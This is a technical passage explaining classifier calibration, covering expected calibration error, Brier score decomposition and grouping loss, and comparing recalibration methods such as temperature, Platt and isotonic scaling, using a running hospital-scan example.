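If the classifier is calibrated, 67% of the scans scored 0.67 are abnormal, as are 5% of those scored 0.05. The confidence of an output is the probability, according to the score *s*, that the output is correct. It is *s* for a flag and 1 − *s* for a clearance.

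Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that a single output matches its score only if the score is 0 or 1, but a group of ten scans scored 0.7 matches that score perfectly if seven are abnormal.

### Calibration with several labels

With two labels, the score for "abnormal" determines the score for "normal", so one calibration condition is enough. A classifier that sorts scans into "normal", "benign" and "malignant" computes three scores that add up to 1, and researchers define calibration for it in several ways.

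The loosest definition pools all the labels and considers only the highest score, which is the classifier's confidence in the label it chose. Of the outputs with a confidence of 0.8, 80% must be correct, whatever their labels. Lane calls this confidence calibration and describes it as the most common form. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call it top-label calibration. Pooling can hide the same difference between flags and clearances that overall accuracy hid. If the hospital's classifier attached a confidence of 0.945 to every output, it would be perfectly calibrated in this sense, because 94.5% of its outputs are correct.

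A stricter definition requires confidence to match accuracy within each predicted label. Of the flags with a confidence of 0.8, 80% must be correct, and the same must hold separately for the clearances. The classifier that always reports 0.945 fails this test. Class-wise calibration also treats each label separately, but it mixes outputs that received the label with outputs that did not. It requires that, of all the scans scored 0.4 for "malignant", 40% are malignant. A scan with that score is labelled "malignant" if the other two scores are 0.3 each, but "benign" if that label has a score of 0.5.

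Calibration within each predicted label puts no constraint on the labels that the classifier passed over. Suppose 1,000 scans score 0.6 for "normal", 0.3 for "benign" and 0.1 for "malignant", and 600 turn out to be normal, 100 benign and 300 malignant. The label "normal" is exactly as reliable as its confidence, but malignancy is three times as common as its score. Calibration of the full vector excludes this case, because it requires every score to match its label's frequency among the scans that share the whole set of scores:

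P(*Y* = *k* | *S* = (*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ, …)) = *s*ₖ for every label *k*.

Calibration within predicted labels and calibration of the full vector both treat a flag and a clearance as different types of output, while confidence calibration doesn't. Full-vector calibration makes the finest distinctions, but checking it takes a lot of data. Ten scores in steps of 0.1 that add up to 1 can form 92,378 combinations, and each would need enough scans to estimate a success rate. Even full-vector calibration treats two scans with identical scores as interchangeable.

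### Measuring calibration error

Few scans have exactly the same score, so analysts usually group the outputs into bins, such as all scores from 0.6 to 0.7. A reliability diagram plots the share of abnormal scans in each bin against the bin's average score. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, and points below it indicate scores that are too high. Lane advises plotting each point at the bin's average score instead of its midpoint, because the scores may cluster at one end of the bin.

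The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b / *N*) × |*ȳ*_b − *s̄*_b|.

Here *n*_b is the number of outputs in bin *b*, *N* is the total number of outputs, *ȳ*_b is the share of abnormal scans in the bin, and *s̄*_b is the bin's average score. For confidence calibration, *ȳ*_b is the share of correct outputs and *s̄*_b is the average confidence. An ECE of 0.05 means that scores differ from the observed frequencies by about five percentage points, averaged over the outputs.

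The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a classifier gives 100 outputs a confidence of 0.6, and 80 of them are correct. It gives another 100 a confidence of 0.8, and 60 are correct. Its confidence is off by 20 points in both groups and is higher for the less reliable one. If each group has its own bin, the ECE is 0.2. If a single bin runs from 0.5 to 1, it holds all 200 outputs. Their average confidence is 0.7 and 140 of them (70%) are correct, so the ECE is zero. Merging bins can never raise the ECE on the same data, because errors in opposite directions cancel and errors in the same direction leave it unchanged.

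Narrower bins let fewer errors cancel, but each bin holds fewer outputs, so chance has a larger effect. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 1,000 outputs scores close to 0.7, the share of correct outputs in each bin will still differ from the average score by chance, and the ECE counts every such difference as an error. This effect is called finite-sample bias. With a single bin, the ECE will be about 1.2 points on average. With ten bins of 100 outputs it will be about 3.7 points, and with 100 bins of ten outputs about 11. An ECE of four points could therefore come from a perfectly calibrated classifier with few outputs per bin, or from a badly calibrated one whose errors mostly cancel, and nobody can tell which without knowing the number of outputs and bins.

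Researchers have proposed many alternatives, and Lane counts 82 major metrics. He recommends estimating the uncertainty of a measured value. In bootstrapping, an analyst draws outputs at random from the test data, with replacement, until she has a new data set of the original size. She computes its ECE, repeats the procedure many times, and looks at the spread of the results. In consistency resampling, she draws only the scores this way and generates new labels at the rates that a calibration curve implies. If she uses the diagonal as the curve, she learns what ECE a perfectly calibrated classifier would get with the same number of outputs and the same bins. Lane also warns against treating calibration as a pass-or-fail test. No real classifier is perfectly calibrated, so a large enough test set will always reveal some error, and the size of that error is more informative than its existence.

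### Three calibrated forecasters

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. Suppose the 1,350 flagged scans in the hospital example came from two scanners. Scanner A produced 900 of them, of which 780 were flagged correctly (86.7%), and scanner B produced 450, of which 120 were flagged correctly (26.7%). Among the cleared scans, the share that are abnormal is the same for both scanners. Three forecasters state the probability that each of the 10,000 scans is abnormal. The base-rate forecaster knows only that 10% of scans are abnormal. The label forecaster also knows whether the classifier flagged the scan, and the scanner forecaster knows both that and which scanner produced it.

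The Brier score compares their forecasts with the truth. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome,

BS = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²,

so lower is better. If a scan's chance of being abnormal is *q* and a forecaster gives it the score *s*, the expected value is (*s* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). A forecaster can do nothing about the second part, and she minimizes the first by reporting *q*.

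When forecasts take only a few values, the Brier score splits into three parts, as *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) sets out, crediting the idea to a paper by Murphy from 1973:

BS = (1/*N*) Σₖ *n*ₖ(*s*ₖ − *ȳ*ₖ)² − (1/*N*) Σₖ *n*ₖ(*ȳ*ₖ − *ȳ*)² + *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*).

Each *k* is a group of scans with the same score, and *ȳ* is the base rate. The first sum is the calibration error. The second is the resolution, which measures how far the groups' rates lie from the base rate. The last term is the uncertainty, which depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts the same scans.

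| Forecaster | Probability of abnormality | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.10 for every scan | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Label | 0.667 if flagged, 0.0116 if cleared | 0 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.040 |
| Scanner | 0.867 if flagged on A, 0.267 if flagged on B, 0.0116 if cleared | 0 | 0.061 | 0.090 | 0.029 |

All three are perfectly calibrated and differ only in resolution. The base-rate forecaster gives every scan the same probability, so its reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal, and a radiologist could not use its forecasts to decide which scan to open first.

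Resolution is closely related to discrimination, which is how well scores separate one kind of case from another, whether or not they match any frequency. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal scan scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for the base-rate forecaster, 0.925 for the label forecaster and 0.939 for the scanner forecaster. The last two are close because the measure consists mostly of easy comparisons between flagged and cleared scans. A radiologist looking at a flag wants to separate correct flags from false alarms, and knowing the scanner helps much more with that. Among the flags alone, the label forecaster gives every scan the same score and so gets 0.5, while the scanner forecaster reaches 0.80.

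### Why a lower Brier score need not mean better calibration

People often use the Brier score to measure calibration, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster can score above 0. The base-rate forecaster, for instance, is perfectly calibrated and gets 0.090. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a score of 0 as perfect calibration and a score of 1 as complete miscalibration, although it adds that the score also reflects accuracy. That description is right about the two extremes. A forecaster who gets 0 gave every abnormal scan a 1 and every normal scan a 0, and is therefore calibrated. The description is misleading for scores in between.

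A badly calibrated forecaster can get a better Brier score than hers. Suppose he treats the classifier's labels as certain, giving every flagged scan a 1 and every cleared scan a 0. A third of his 1s are wrong, but his Brier score is the share of all outputs that are wrong, 0.055, well below her 0.090. Calibration error accounts for 0.015 of his score, and his better resolution more than makes up for it.

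*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) demonstrates the same problem with simulated patients whose true risks are known. In one simulation, where the risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one model overstates every risk by 0.1 and another adds or subtracts 0.1 at random. The first model's average prediction is almost 0.1 too high, while the second's is right. Both have a median Brier score of 0.176, because squaring removes the direction of an error.

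Comparisons between populations are even less informative. In Hoessly's simulations, a model for osteoporosis that overstates every risk by 0.1 gets a better median Brier score (0.064) than a model for smoking that predicts every true risk exactly (0.168), because osteoporosis is easier to forecast in that population. A forecaster who reports only the base rate would be perfectly calibrated both where 1% of scans are abnormal and where half are, but would score 0.0099 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Hoessly recommends comparing Brier scores only on the same data and checking calibration separately, with a calibration curve or by comparing the average prediction with the observed rate.

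### Grouping loss

The label forecaster gives every flag 0.667, but flags from scanner A are correct more often than that and flags from scanner B less often. Her forecasts are calibrated because the two differences cancel, as they did in the bin that combined 0.6 and 0.8. Narrower bins wouldn't separate the two groups here, because every flag has the same score.

Grouping loss measures what this costs. Let *Q* be the probability that a scan is abnormal given everything in the classifier's input, and let *C* be the share of abnormal scans among those with the same score. The expected Brier score is then the sum of three losses:

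E[(*S* − *C*)²] + E[(*C* − *Q*)²] + E[*Q*(1 − *Q*)].

The first is the calibration loss, the gap between the score and the observed frequency. The second is the grouping loss, the variance of *Q* among scans that share a score, averaged over all scores. The third is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for someone who knew every *Q*. Perez-Lebel and colleagues take this decomposition from earlier work by Meelis Kull and Peter Flach. They illustrate the grouping loss with a classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to everyone in a group. In one subgroup everybody has cancer, and in another only 20% do.

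Two thirds of the hospital's flags come from scanner A, whose rate is 0.2 above the average, and one third come from scanner B, whose rate is 0.4 below it. The variance is (2/3) × 0.04 + (1/3) × 0.16 = 0.08. Flags make up 13.5% of all scans, so they contribute 0.135 × 0.08 = 0.0108 to the grouping loss. The scanner forecaster's Brier score is better than the label forecaster's by the same amount. The true grouping loss may be higher, because flags from scanner A may also differ from one another.

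How much of the loss is irreducible depends on what the input includes. If the classifier receives only the image, and the image gives no hint of the scanner, the 0.0108 is irreducible for that classifier. It becomes grouping loss only when someone adds the scanner to the input. If the input were as detailed as Dawid's "deep" risk requires, every *Q* might be 0 or 1, and none of the loss would then be irreducible. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call *Q* the "true posterior probability", but its value depends on what the input includes.

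A developer can reduce grouping loss by dividing the scans more finely, but then has to estimate each group's rate from fewer cases. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) illustrates this with decision trees, which use a series of tests to sort items into groups and give every item in a group the same score. A tree with no tests, which puts everything in one group, has a calibration loss of 0 and a grouping loss of 0.15. In a second case, the grouping loss falls to 0.12, but the calibration loss rises to 0.29, so the total is worse. The scanner forecaster avoided this problem only because she had hundreds of flags from each scanner.

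### Estimating grouping loss in neural networks

Nobody observes *Q*, so the grouping loss can't be computed directly. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound instead. They sort outputs into bins by confidence, as for a reliability diagram. Within each bin, they train a small decision tree on half the outputs to find regions where the success rate differs, using the features that the network computes just before its final layer. They then measure each region's success rate on the other half. The halves have to be separate because a tree trained on the same outputs used to measure success rates might draw its regions around the correct ones, as *T*⁺ did in the proof against Beebe's rule.

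The variance of these success rates would overstate the lower bound, partly because of chance. If the hospital split its 1,350 flags at random into 135 groups of ten, the groups' success rates would have a variance of about 0.022 even if all the flags were equally reliable. Outputs in the same bin also have somewhat different confidences, which alone would make their success rates differ. Binning thus makes calibration error look smaller and grouping loss look larger. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract an estimate of both effects. On simulated data with a known grouping loss, the corrected estimate was close to the true value when the regions were small enough, while the uncorrected one was far too high. They suggest about 15 bins and around a dozen outputs per region.

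They applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, and tested them on 30,000 pictures that showed the same kinds of objects in other forms, such as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss, both before and after the researchers adjusted the scores to match observed frequencies. One network, ConvNeXt Tiny, was well calibrated after this adjustment but strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. Grouping loss also differed between networks of similar accuracy. ViT L-16 had less than ConvNeXt Tiny and was slightly more accurate. When Perez-Lebel and colleagues inspected the images, the regions seemed to reflect how realistic a picture was, or whether it showed, for example, a painting or a toy.

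On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the same networks showed little or no grouping loss. The pattern was similar for BART, a language model fine-tuned on five topics to judge whether a question belonged to a given topic. There was grouping loss on five other topics, but no evidence of it on the original five. This suggests that calibrated scores hide more variation when the items are unfamiliar. The results don't rule out hidden variation on familiar items, because the method gives only a lower bound and can miss differences that the tree doesn't find. The image results also use confidence calibration, which pools all the labels, so some of the hidden variation may be between labels.

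Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, looked for the same effect in answers from language models. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and scored each answer by how well it agreed with the model's other answers to the same question. Overall, the scores were close to the observed success rates. The match was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Yet the estimated grouping loss for birth dates was only about 0.002. Because grouping loss is an average over all answers, it can stay low even when the scores are very inaccurate for a small group, so a low figure offers little reassurance to a user asking about such a group.

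### When the hidden differences change a decision

Knowing which scanner produced a flag doesn't help a radiologist who would respond the same way to both. At the hospital's earlier threshold of 10%, for example, she follows up flags from both scanners. But if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, her threshold is 50%. The label forecaster's 0.667 is above that, so if she relies on it, she treats every flag as abnormal and makes 450 errors. If she knows the scanner, she treats flags from A as abnormal and flags from B as normal, and makes 240 errors, 120 with each scanner.

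Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derive limits on this cost for any calibrated score. Let *c* be the score, *t* the decision threshold, *V* the variance of *Q* among the items with that score, and *U* the cost of a miss plus the cost of a false alarm. If *c* is at or above *t*, the average extra cost per item, compared with knowing every *Q*, is at least

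*U* × max(0, *V* − (1 − *c*)(*c* − *t*))

and at most

½ *U* × (√(*V* + (*c* − *t*)²) − (*c* − *t*)).

For the hospital's flags, *c* is 0.667, *t* is 0.5, *V* is 0.08, and *U* is 2 if each error counts as 1. The limits are 0.049 and 0.162 extra errors per flag, or 66 and 218 over the 1,350 flags. The actual figure in the example is 210, close to the upper limit. Both limits are highest when the score is at the threshold, so a hidden difference between flags is most likely to cause extra errors where the radiologist was already unsure.

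The same researchers used 6 language models, 14 hate speech datasets and 11 decision thresholds to test which measurements predict how much decisions improve when the scores are improved. ECE and similar metrics were very poor predictors of the gain from recalibration, because a score can be wrong without being on the wrong side of the threshold. An estimate based on the errors that cross the threshold correlated strongly with the gain (*r*² = 0.88). For the further gain from methods that also use the text itself, such as fine-tuning, an estimate based on grouping loss reached an *r*² of about 0.5, while calibration errors, the Brier score and discrimination all stayed at or below 0.1. A hospital deciding whether its scores are good enough should therefore look at the errors near its own threshold before an average over all scores.

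### What "0.67" says about one flag

Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2022) collect passages from well-regarded works that equate a calibrated score with the true probability for the individual case. A radiologist who reads "0.67" on a flagged scan can easily make the same mistake. If the classifier is calibrated for the scans her hospital now sees, the score means that about two thirds of scans with that score are abnormal. If she has no other relevant information, her degree of belief that this scan is abnormal should be 0.67.

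Calibration fixes only the average chance of abnormality across these flags, so the radiologist can't conclude that the chance for a particular scan is 0.67, or even close to it, given everything in the image and the patient's record. The average would be two thirds if every flag had a chance of two thirds, but also if 900 were certain abnormalities and 450 were certain false alarms. At most 37% of the flags can have a chance of 10% or less, because otherwise the average would fall below two thirds even if all the others were certain to be abnormal. If she follows up every scan with a chance above 10%, she therefore knows that at least 63% of these flags warrant follow-up, but not whether the one in front of her does. If she notices that it came from scanner B, she should lower her estimate to 0.267, even though the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

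## How confidence scores are recalibrated

Recalibration adjusts a trained classifier's scores to match observed frequencies, without changing the classifier itself. For example, if only 81% of the scans that a classifier scores 0.95 turn out to be abnormal, a hospital can have the software display 0.81 instead. To do this, the hospital needs a map, a rule that turns each old score into a new one. It fits this map on a calibration set of labeled scans that were not used for training. Recalibration methods differ mainly in which maps they allow.

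Recalibration attracted wide interest after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that neural networks of the time were overconfident. Research from 2005 had found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated scores on tasks with two labels. The 2017 paper compared an old five-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5%, against 4.9% for the smaller network.

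Guo and colleagues' explanation starts from the log loss, which such networks are trained to reduce. The log loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability given to the true label. Once a network labels nearly every training example correctly, further training can lower the loss only by pushing those probabilities closer to 1. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the same images got worse. They found that larger networks were worse calibrated, but did not claim to have shown the cause.

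This finding may not hold for newer models. Lane cites later work by Minderer and colleagues, who found that a model's structure affected its calibration more than its size did, and that recent image models were among the best calibrated. A developer should therefore measure a model's calibration error before trying to correct it.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Both methods work on log-odds. The log-odds of a score *s* are log(*s*/(1 − *s*)), so a score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.95 has 2.94, and 0.05 has −2.94. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns log-odds *z* back into a score.

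Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number *T*, the temperature:

new score = σ(log-odds / *T*).

A temperature of 2 halves the log-odds of a 0.95 score from 2.94 to 1.47, which gives a new score of 0.81. A score of 0.05 becomes 0.19. Temperatures above 1 pull scores towards 0.5, and temperatures below 1 push them away from it. The developer chooses the temperature with the lowest log loss on the calibration set, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

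Overconfidence also makes low scores too low. Suppose the hospital follows up every scan with at least a 10% chance of being abnormal, and the right temperature is 2. A 10% chance then corresponds to an original score of 0.012. If the hospital used the original scores, it would wrongly clear all the scans scored between 0.012 and 0.10.

Temperature scaling can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. In a population where only 1% of scans are abnormal, 15.4% of the hospital's flags would be correct instead of 66.7%, and no temperature turns 0.667 into 0.154. Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999 for an older kind of classifier, can make this correction because it has a second parameter:

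new score = σ(*a* × log-odds + *b*).

With *a* = 1 and *b* = −2.40, a score of 0.667 becomes 0.154, and the 1.2% chance that a cleared scan is abnormal becomes 0.1%. Both adjusted figures are correct for the new population. Temperature scaling is the special case where *b* = 0 and *a* = 1/*T*.

Platt scaling fails when the relation between old and correct log-odds is not a straight line. Suppose that 10% of the scans scored 0.1 are abnormal, 50% of those scored 0.6, and 99% of those scored 0.9. In log-odds, a line through the last two points gives the scans scored 0.1 a new score of about 0.001, a hundred times too low. Two extensions with three parameters allow the line to bend. Beta calibration gives log(*s*) and log(1 − *s*) separate weights, and quadratic scaling adds the square of the log-odds.

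### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning replaces each score with an observed rate. The developer divides the calibration scans into bins by score and computes the share of abnormal scans in each bin. If 320 of the 400 calibration scans scored between 0.9 and 1 are abnormal, every future scan in that range gets a recalibrated score of 0.80. The method fits one number per bin, so ten bins require ten numbers. The bins can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of scans, but equal widths often leave some bins nearly empty. A rate of 0.80 estimated from 25 scans has a standard deviation of eight percentage points, so a bin of higher scores can easily end up with a lower rate than the bin below it by chance.

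Isotonic regression also produces a step function, but it finds the steps from the data. Among all maps that never decrease, it picks the one with the smallest squared error on the calibration set. The usual algorithm starts by giving each scan its own outcome, 0 or 1, and then works up the list of scores. Whenever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm pools the two and averages them, and it keeps pooling until the order is right. For eight scans the result might look like this:

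| Old score | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| New score | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

The number of steps depends on the data, so isotonic regression has no fixed number of parameters. As *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) explains, it can correct any distortion that leaves the order of scores intact, but it is more prone to overfitting than Platt scaling. In the table, the new scores of 0 and 1 are each based on a single scan. If the next scan scored 0.55 is abnormal, the map will have given that outcome a probability of 0, and the log loss will be infinite.

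Isotonic regression also can't fix scores that are in the wrong order. In the earlier example, outputs with a confidence of 0.6 were correct 80% of the time and those with 0.8 only 60% of the time. Isotonic regression would give all of them 0.70, while histogram binning with a separate bin for each group would recover both rates.

Smooth maps and step functions treat scores crowded near 1 differently. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a group of decisions with a median confidence of 0.999. The fitted Platt map (*a* = 0.25, *b* = −0.45) turns 0.999 into about 0.78 and still gives slightly different confidences slightly different values. Histogram binning and isotonic regression, which produce step functions, can distinguish scores only as finely as the group's data allow. The paper's histogram binning requires at least ten items per bin, but its isotonic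 regression has no such minimum, which matters in very small groups.

### Equal scores stay equal

All four methods use only the scores. Two scans with the same score get the same new score, however much the scans differ. The label forecaster gave 0.667 to flags from both scanners, so no map of that score can separate scanner A's flags from scanner B's, and the grouping loss remains. The hospital could fit a separate map for each scanner, but that would use information beyond the score. With three or more labels, a map can use the whole set of scores, but two scans with identical sets still get identical results.

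The methods differ in what they do to scans with different scores. This table assumes two labels:

| Method | Fitted numbers | Order of the scores | Merges different scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Kept | No |
| Platt scaling | 2 | Kept if *a* is positive | No |
| Isotonic regression | One per step | Never reversed | Yes |
| Histogram binning | One per bin | Can be reversed | Yes |

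If a recalibration map keeps scores in the same order and never gives two different scores the same value, discrimination doesn't change. A hospital that sends the 100 highest-scoring scans to a specialist would send the same 100 before and after Platt scaling. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted Platt maps to the confidence that language models stated for their answers. The slope *a* was positive in all 22 combinations of model and task, so recalibration never changed which answers a user would keep by accepting, say, the most confident half.

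Temperature scaling keeps the order of the labels within each output, so the chosen label and the accuracy stay the same. But with more than two labels, it can change which of two outputs has the higher confidence. At a temperature of 2, a scan with scores of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 gets a confidence of 0.52, while one with scores of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 gets 0.47.

Applying a map to a classifier's scores can't reduce the part of the Brier score that would remain after perfect calibration, which is the grouping loss plus the irreducible loss (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026, *CalArena*). That part stays the same if the map is one-to-one and can rise if the map merges scores. Centred isotonic regression limits this rise by drawing sloping lines between the middles of the steps in ordinary isotonic regression, so that different scores mostly keep different values.

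A low calibration error after recalibration is weak evidence that the scores are useful. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested several confidence scores for language models that answer questions about another model's internal states. When the calibration and test items came from a random split, all four recalibration methods brought the expected calibration error of almost every score close to zero, including the least informative scores, but the scores still differed in how well they separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

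### What can be guaranteed without assumptions

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, define a guarantee that recalibration will work for every two-label classifier and every distribution of items. With probability at least 1 − α, the new score of a future item must lie within ε of the true rate among items with that score, and ε must shrink to zero as the calibration set grows. They prove that no method whose maps are always one-to-one can meet this condition. This includes temperature scaling, Platt scaling and beta calibration, given the usual limits on their parameters.

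Suppose two hospitals use scores that can take any value in a range, so no two scans get the same score. In the first hospital, every scan has a 50% chance of being abnormal, whatever its score. In the second, each exact score always goes with the same outcome, but the two outcomes are so finely mixed along the scale that no pattern is visible. Calibration data from the two hospitals look alike because no score repeats. A one-to-one map that moves every score close to 0.5 is nearly calibrated in the first hospital, but in the second it is wrong by about 50 percentage points at every score.

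A one-to-one map only relabels the scores, so scans that share a new score also shared an old one. If the new score were guaranteed to lie within ε of the true rate, it would give an interval of width 2ε for the rate at every score. But an interval that is valid for every distribution must in some cases be at least 0.5 − α wide on average, however large the calibration set is. At α = 0.1, ε therefore can't be less than 0.2.

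Histogram binning escapes this result because it pools many scores under one value. In the second hospital, half the scans in a wide bin are abnormal, so a new score of 0.5 is correct for the bin. Gupta and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − α, the error in every one of *B* bins is at most

√(2*V* log(3*B*/α)/*n*) + 3 log(3*B*/α)/*n*,

where *n* is the number of calibration scans in the bin and *V* is the variance of their outcomes, which is at most 0.25. The developer must set the bin boundaries using other data, and future scans must come from the same distribution as the calibration scans. With 10,000 scans in ten equal bins and α = 0.1, the limit is at most seven points. With 100 bins of 100 scans, it can reach 44 points, which is useless.

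Binning provides this guarantee but loses resolution. If one bin runs from 0.05 to 0.15, a scan with a 6% chance of being abnormal gets the same score as one with a 14% chance, although a hospital with a 10% threshold should treat them differently. Isotonic regression also merges scores, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to it. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) cites work by van der Laan and colleagues that establishes guarantees for isotonic calibration as the data grow without limit.

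The theorem is not a strong reason to avoid Platt scaling. Hospitals like the second one are probably rare, and a developer can exclude them by assuming that scans with nearly equal scores have nearly equal rates. She then has to rely on that assumption and on tests with real data instead of a theorem.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Smooth maps have performed better in tests on real data. Berta and colleagues compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing a classifier with a data set. They ranked the methods by how much each lowered the Brier score on the same test items. The Brier score is usually a poor measure of calibration, but it works here because a map of the scores can lower it only by improving calibration.

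With two labels, the best methods on average were quadratic scaling, Platt scaling of the log-odds, and beta calibration. Histogram binning did well on ECE but often gave a worse Brier score than no recalibration. Platt scaling did badly on the older tabular classifiers when applied directly to the scores, as a widely used software library does. One likely reason is that σ(*as* + *b*) can't leave all scores unchanged, so it distorts scores that were already right.

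The benefit of recalibration depended on the classifier. Berta and colleagues compared recalibration methods with each other and with the unadjusted scores, and calculated how often each won. For older classifiers on tabular data, the best method won about 60% of its comparisons and the unadjusted scores won about 50%. For image classifiers with two labels, the best method won more than 80% and the unadjusted scores won less than 20%.

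In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) tested five methods on 21 classifiers for two-label tabular tasks. Beta calibration lowered log loss in 67.1% of cases, and Platt scaling in only 49.8%. Isotonic regression lowered the Brier score but slightly raised log loss on average, perhaps because log loss penalizes wrong scores of 0 and 1 so heavily. Venn–Abers prediction reduced log loss the most, by an average of 14.2%. This method fits isotonic regression twice for each new item, once as if its label were 0 and once as if it were 1, and combines the two results. Several of the strongest classifiers seldom benefited from any method.

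*CalArena* doesn't cover language models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues, 2025) tested a classifier built on RoBERTa, an older language model, that decides whether two database entries describe the same thing. Temperature scaling reduced ECE by up to 23.8% without changing the labels. But on the data set where ECE fell most, a related measure that gives more weight to large errors rose from 0.056 to 0.063.

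*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compared all four methods on the confidence that small language models state for their answers. The questions were general-knowledge questions (PopQA and NQOpen) and multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU). These are the ECE values:

| Model and questions | Before | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
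| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.191 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 |

Temperature scaling did poorly in the first three rows, probably because the models stated high confidence in answers that were mostly wrong. It can lower a confidence of 0.9 no further than 0.5, which is still too high if only 20% of the answers are correct. Platt scaling can go below 0.5, but its very low ECE doesn't show that the new scores separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model states much the same confidence every time, Platt scaling can achieve a low ECE just by replacing that confidence with the overall success rate.

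Some comparisons favour isotonic regression. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), it often reduced ECE the most for language models answering mathematical questions. But ECE tends to favour step functions, which isotonic regression produces, so a lower Brier score would be stronger evidence. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) measured both ECE and Brier score for five classifiers that predict which telephone customers will leave, and found isotonic regression best for four of them. Temperature scaling failed on classifiers trained with extra weight on the rarer label. Such weighting tends to shift the log-odds, and temperature scaling can't undo that shift.

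There is less evidence about language models that are simply prompted to choose a label. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) predicts that temperature scaling on a small labelled set would improve these models' calibration without changing their discrimination, but does not test this prediction. For a classifier with two labels, Platt scaling of the log-odds or beta calibration seems a sensible first choice. With many labels and little data, temperature scaling is safer.

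### How much data, and when recalibration does harm

Temperature scaling uses the whole calibration set to fit one number, so it can work with fewer items than methods that estimate each bin separately. With ten bins, a developer needs up to 100 scans per bin, or 1,000 in total, to reduce the standard deviation of every bin's rate to five percentage points. Reducing it to two points takes up to 6,250 scans in total. Even a method with few parameters can have too few examples of the rarer label, because 500 scans with a 10% base rate include only about 50 abnormal ones. Kamsteeg and colleagues' smallest calibration sets had 109 pairs. On one of them, temperature scaling lowered the average ECE from 0.039 to 0.035, but results varied between runs by more than this.

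Having many parameters can make calibration much worse. Matrix scaling, an extension of Platt scaling to many labels, has 10,100 parameters when there are 100 labels. When Guo and colleagues fitted it to the large CIFAR-100 network with 5,000 calibration images, the ECE rose from 16.5% to 25.5%. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. But Berta and colleagues found that a version of matrix scaling with suitable penalties on its parameters did best on average when there were several labels, so the number of parameters is not a problem in itself.

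Recalibrating scores that are already well calibrated can make them worse, because there is little error to remove and the recalibration map adds some of its own. A classifier that Guo and colleagues tested on Reuters news articles had an expected calibration error of 0.85% before recalibration. Temperature scaling raised it to 0.91%, isotonic regression to 1.15%, and histogram binning to 1.75%. Setting aside a calibration set also leaves fewer items for training. Manokhin and Grønhaug note that when a strong classifier did worse after recalibration in their tests, they couldn't separate the effect of the map from that of the smaller training set.

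A map can also fail on items unlike those used to fit it. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, the correct answers were secret words. Recalibration was harder when the calibration set contained ten of the words and the test set contained the other ten, because the difficulty of one word did not fully predict the difficulty of another. A hospital that fits its map on scans from one department runs the same risk when it uses the map in another, and may have to refit the map as patients and equipment change.

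Recalibrating scores also requires changing any threshold chosen for the old ones. At a temperature of 2, an old threshold of 0.95 corresponds to a new one of 0.81. If a hospital recalibrates its scores but keeps the threshold at 0.95, it will flag only scans that originally scored above 0.997.

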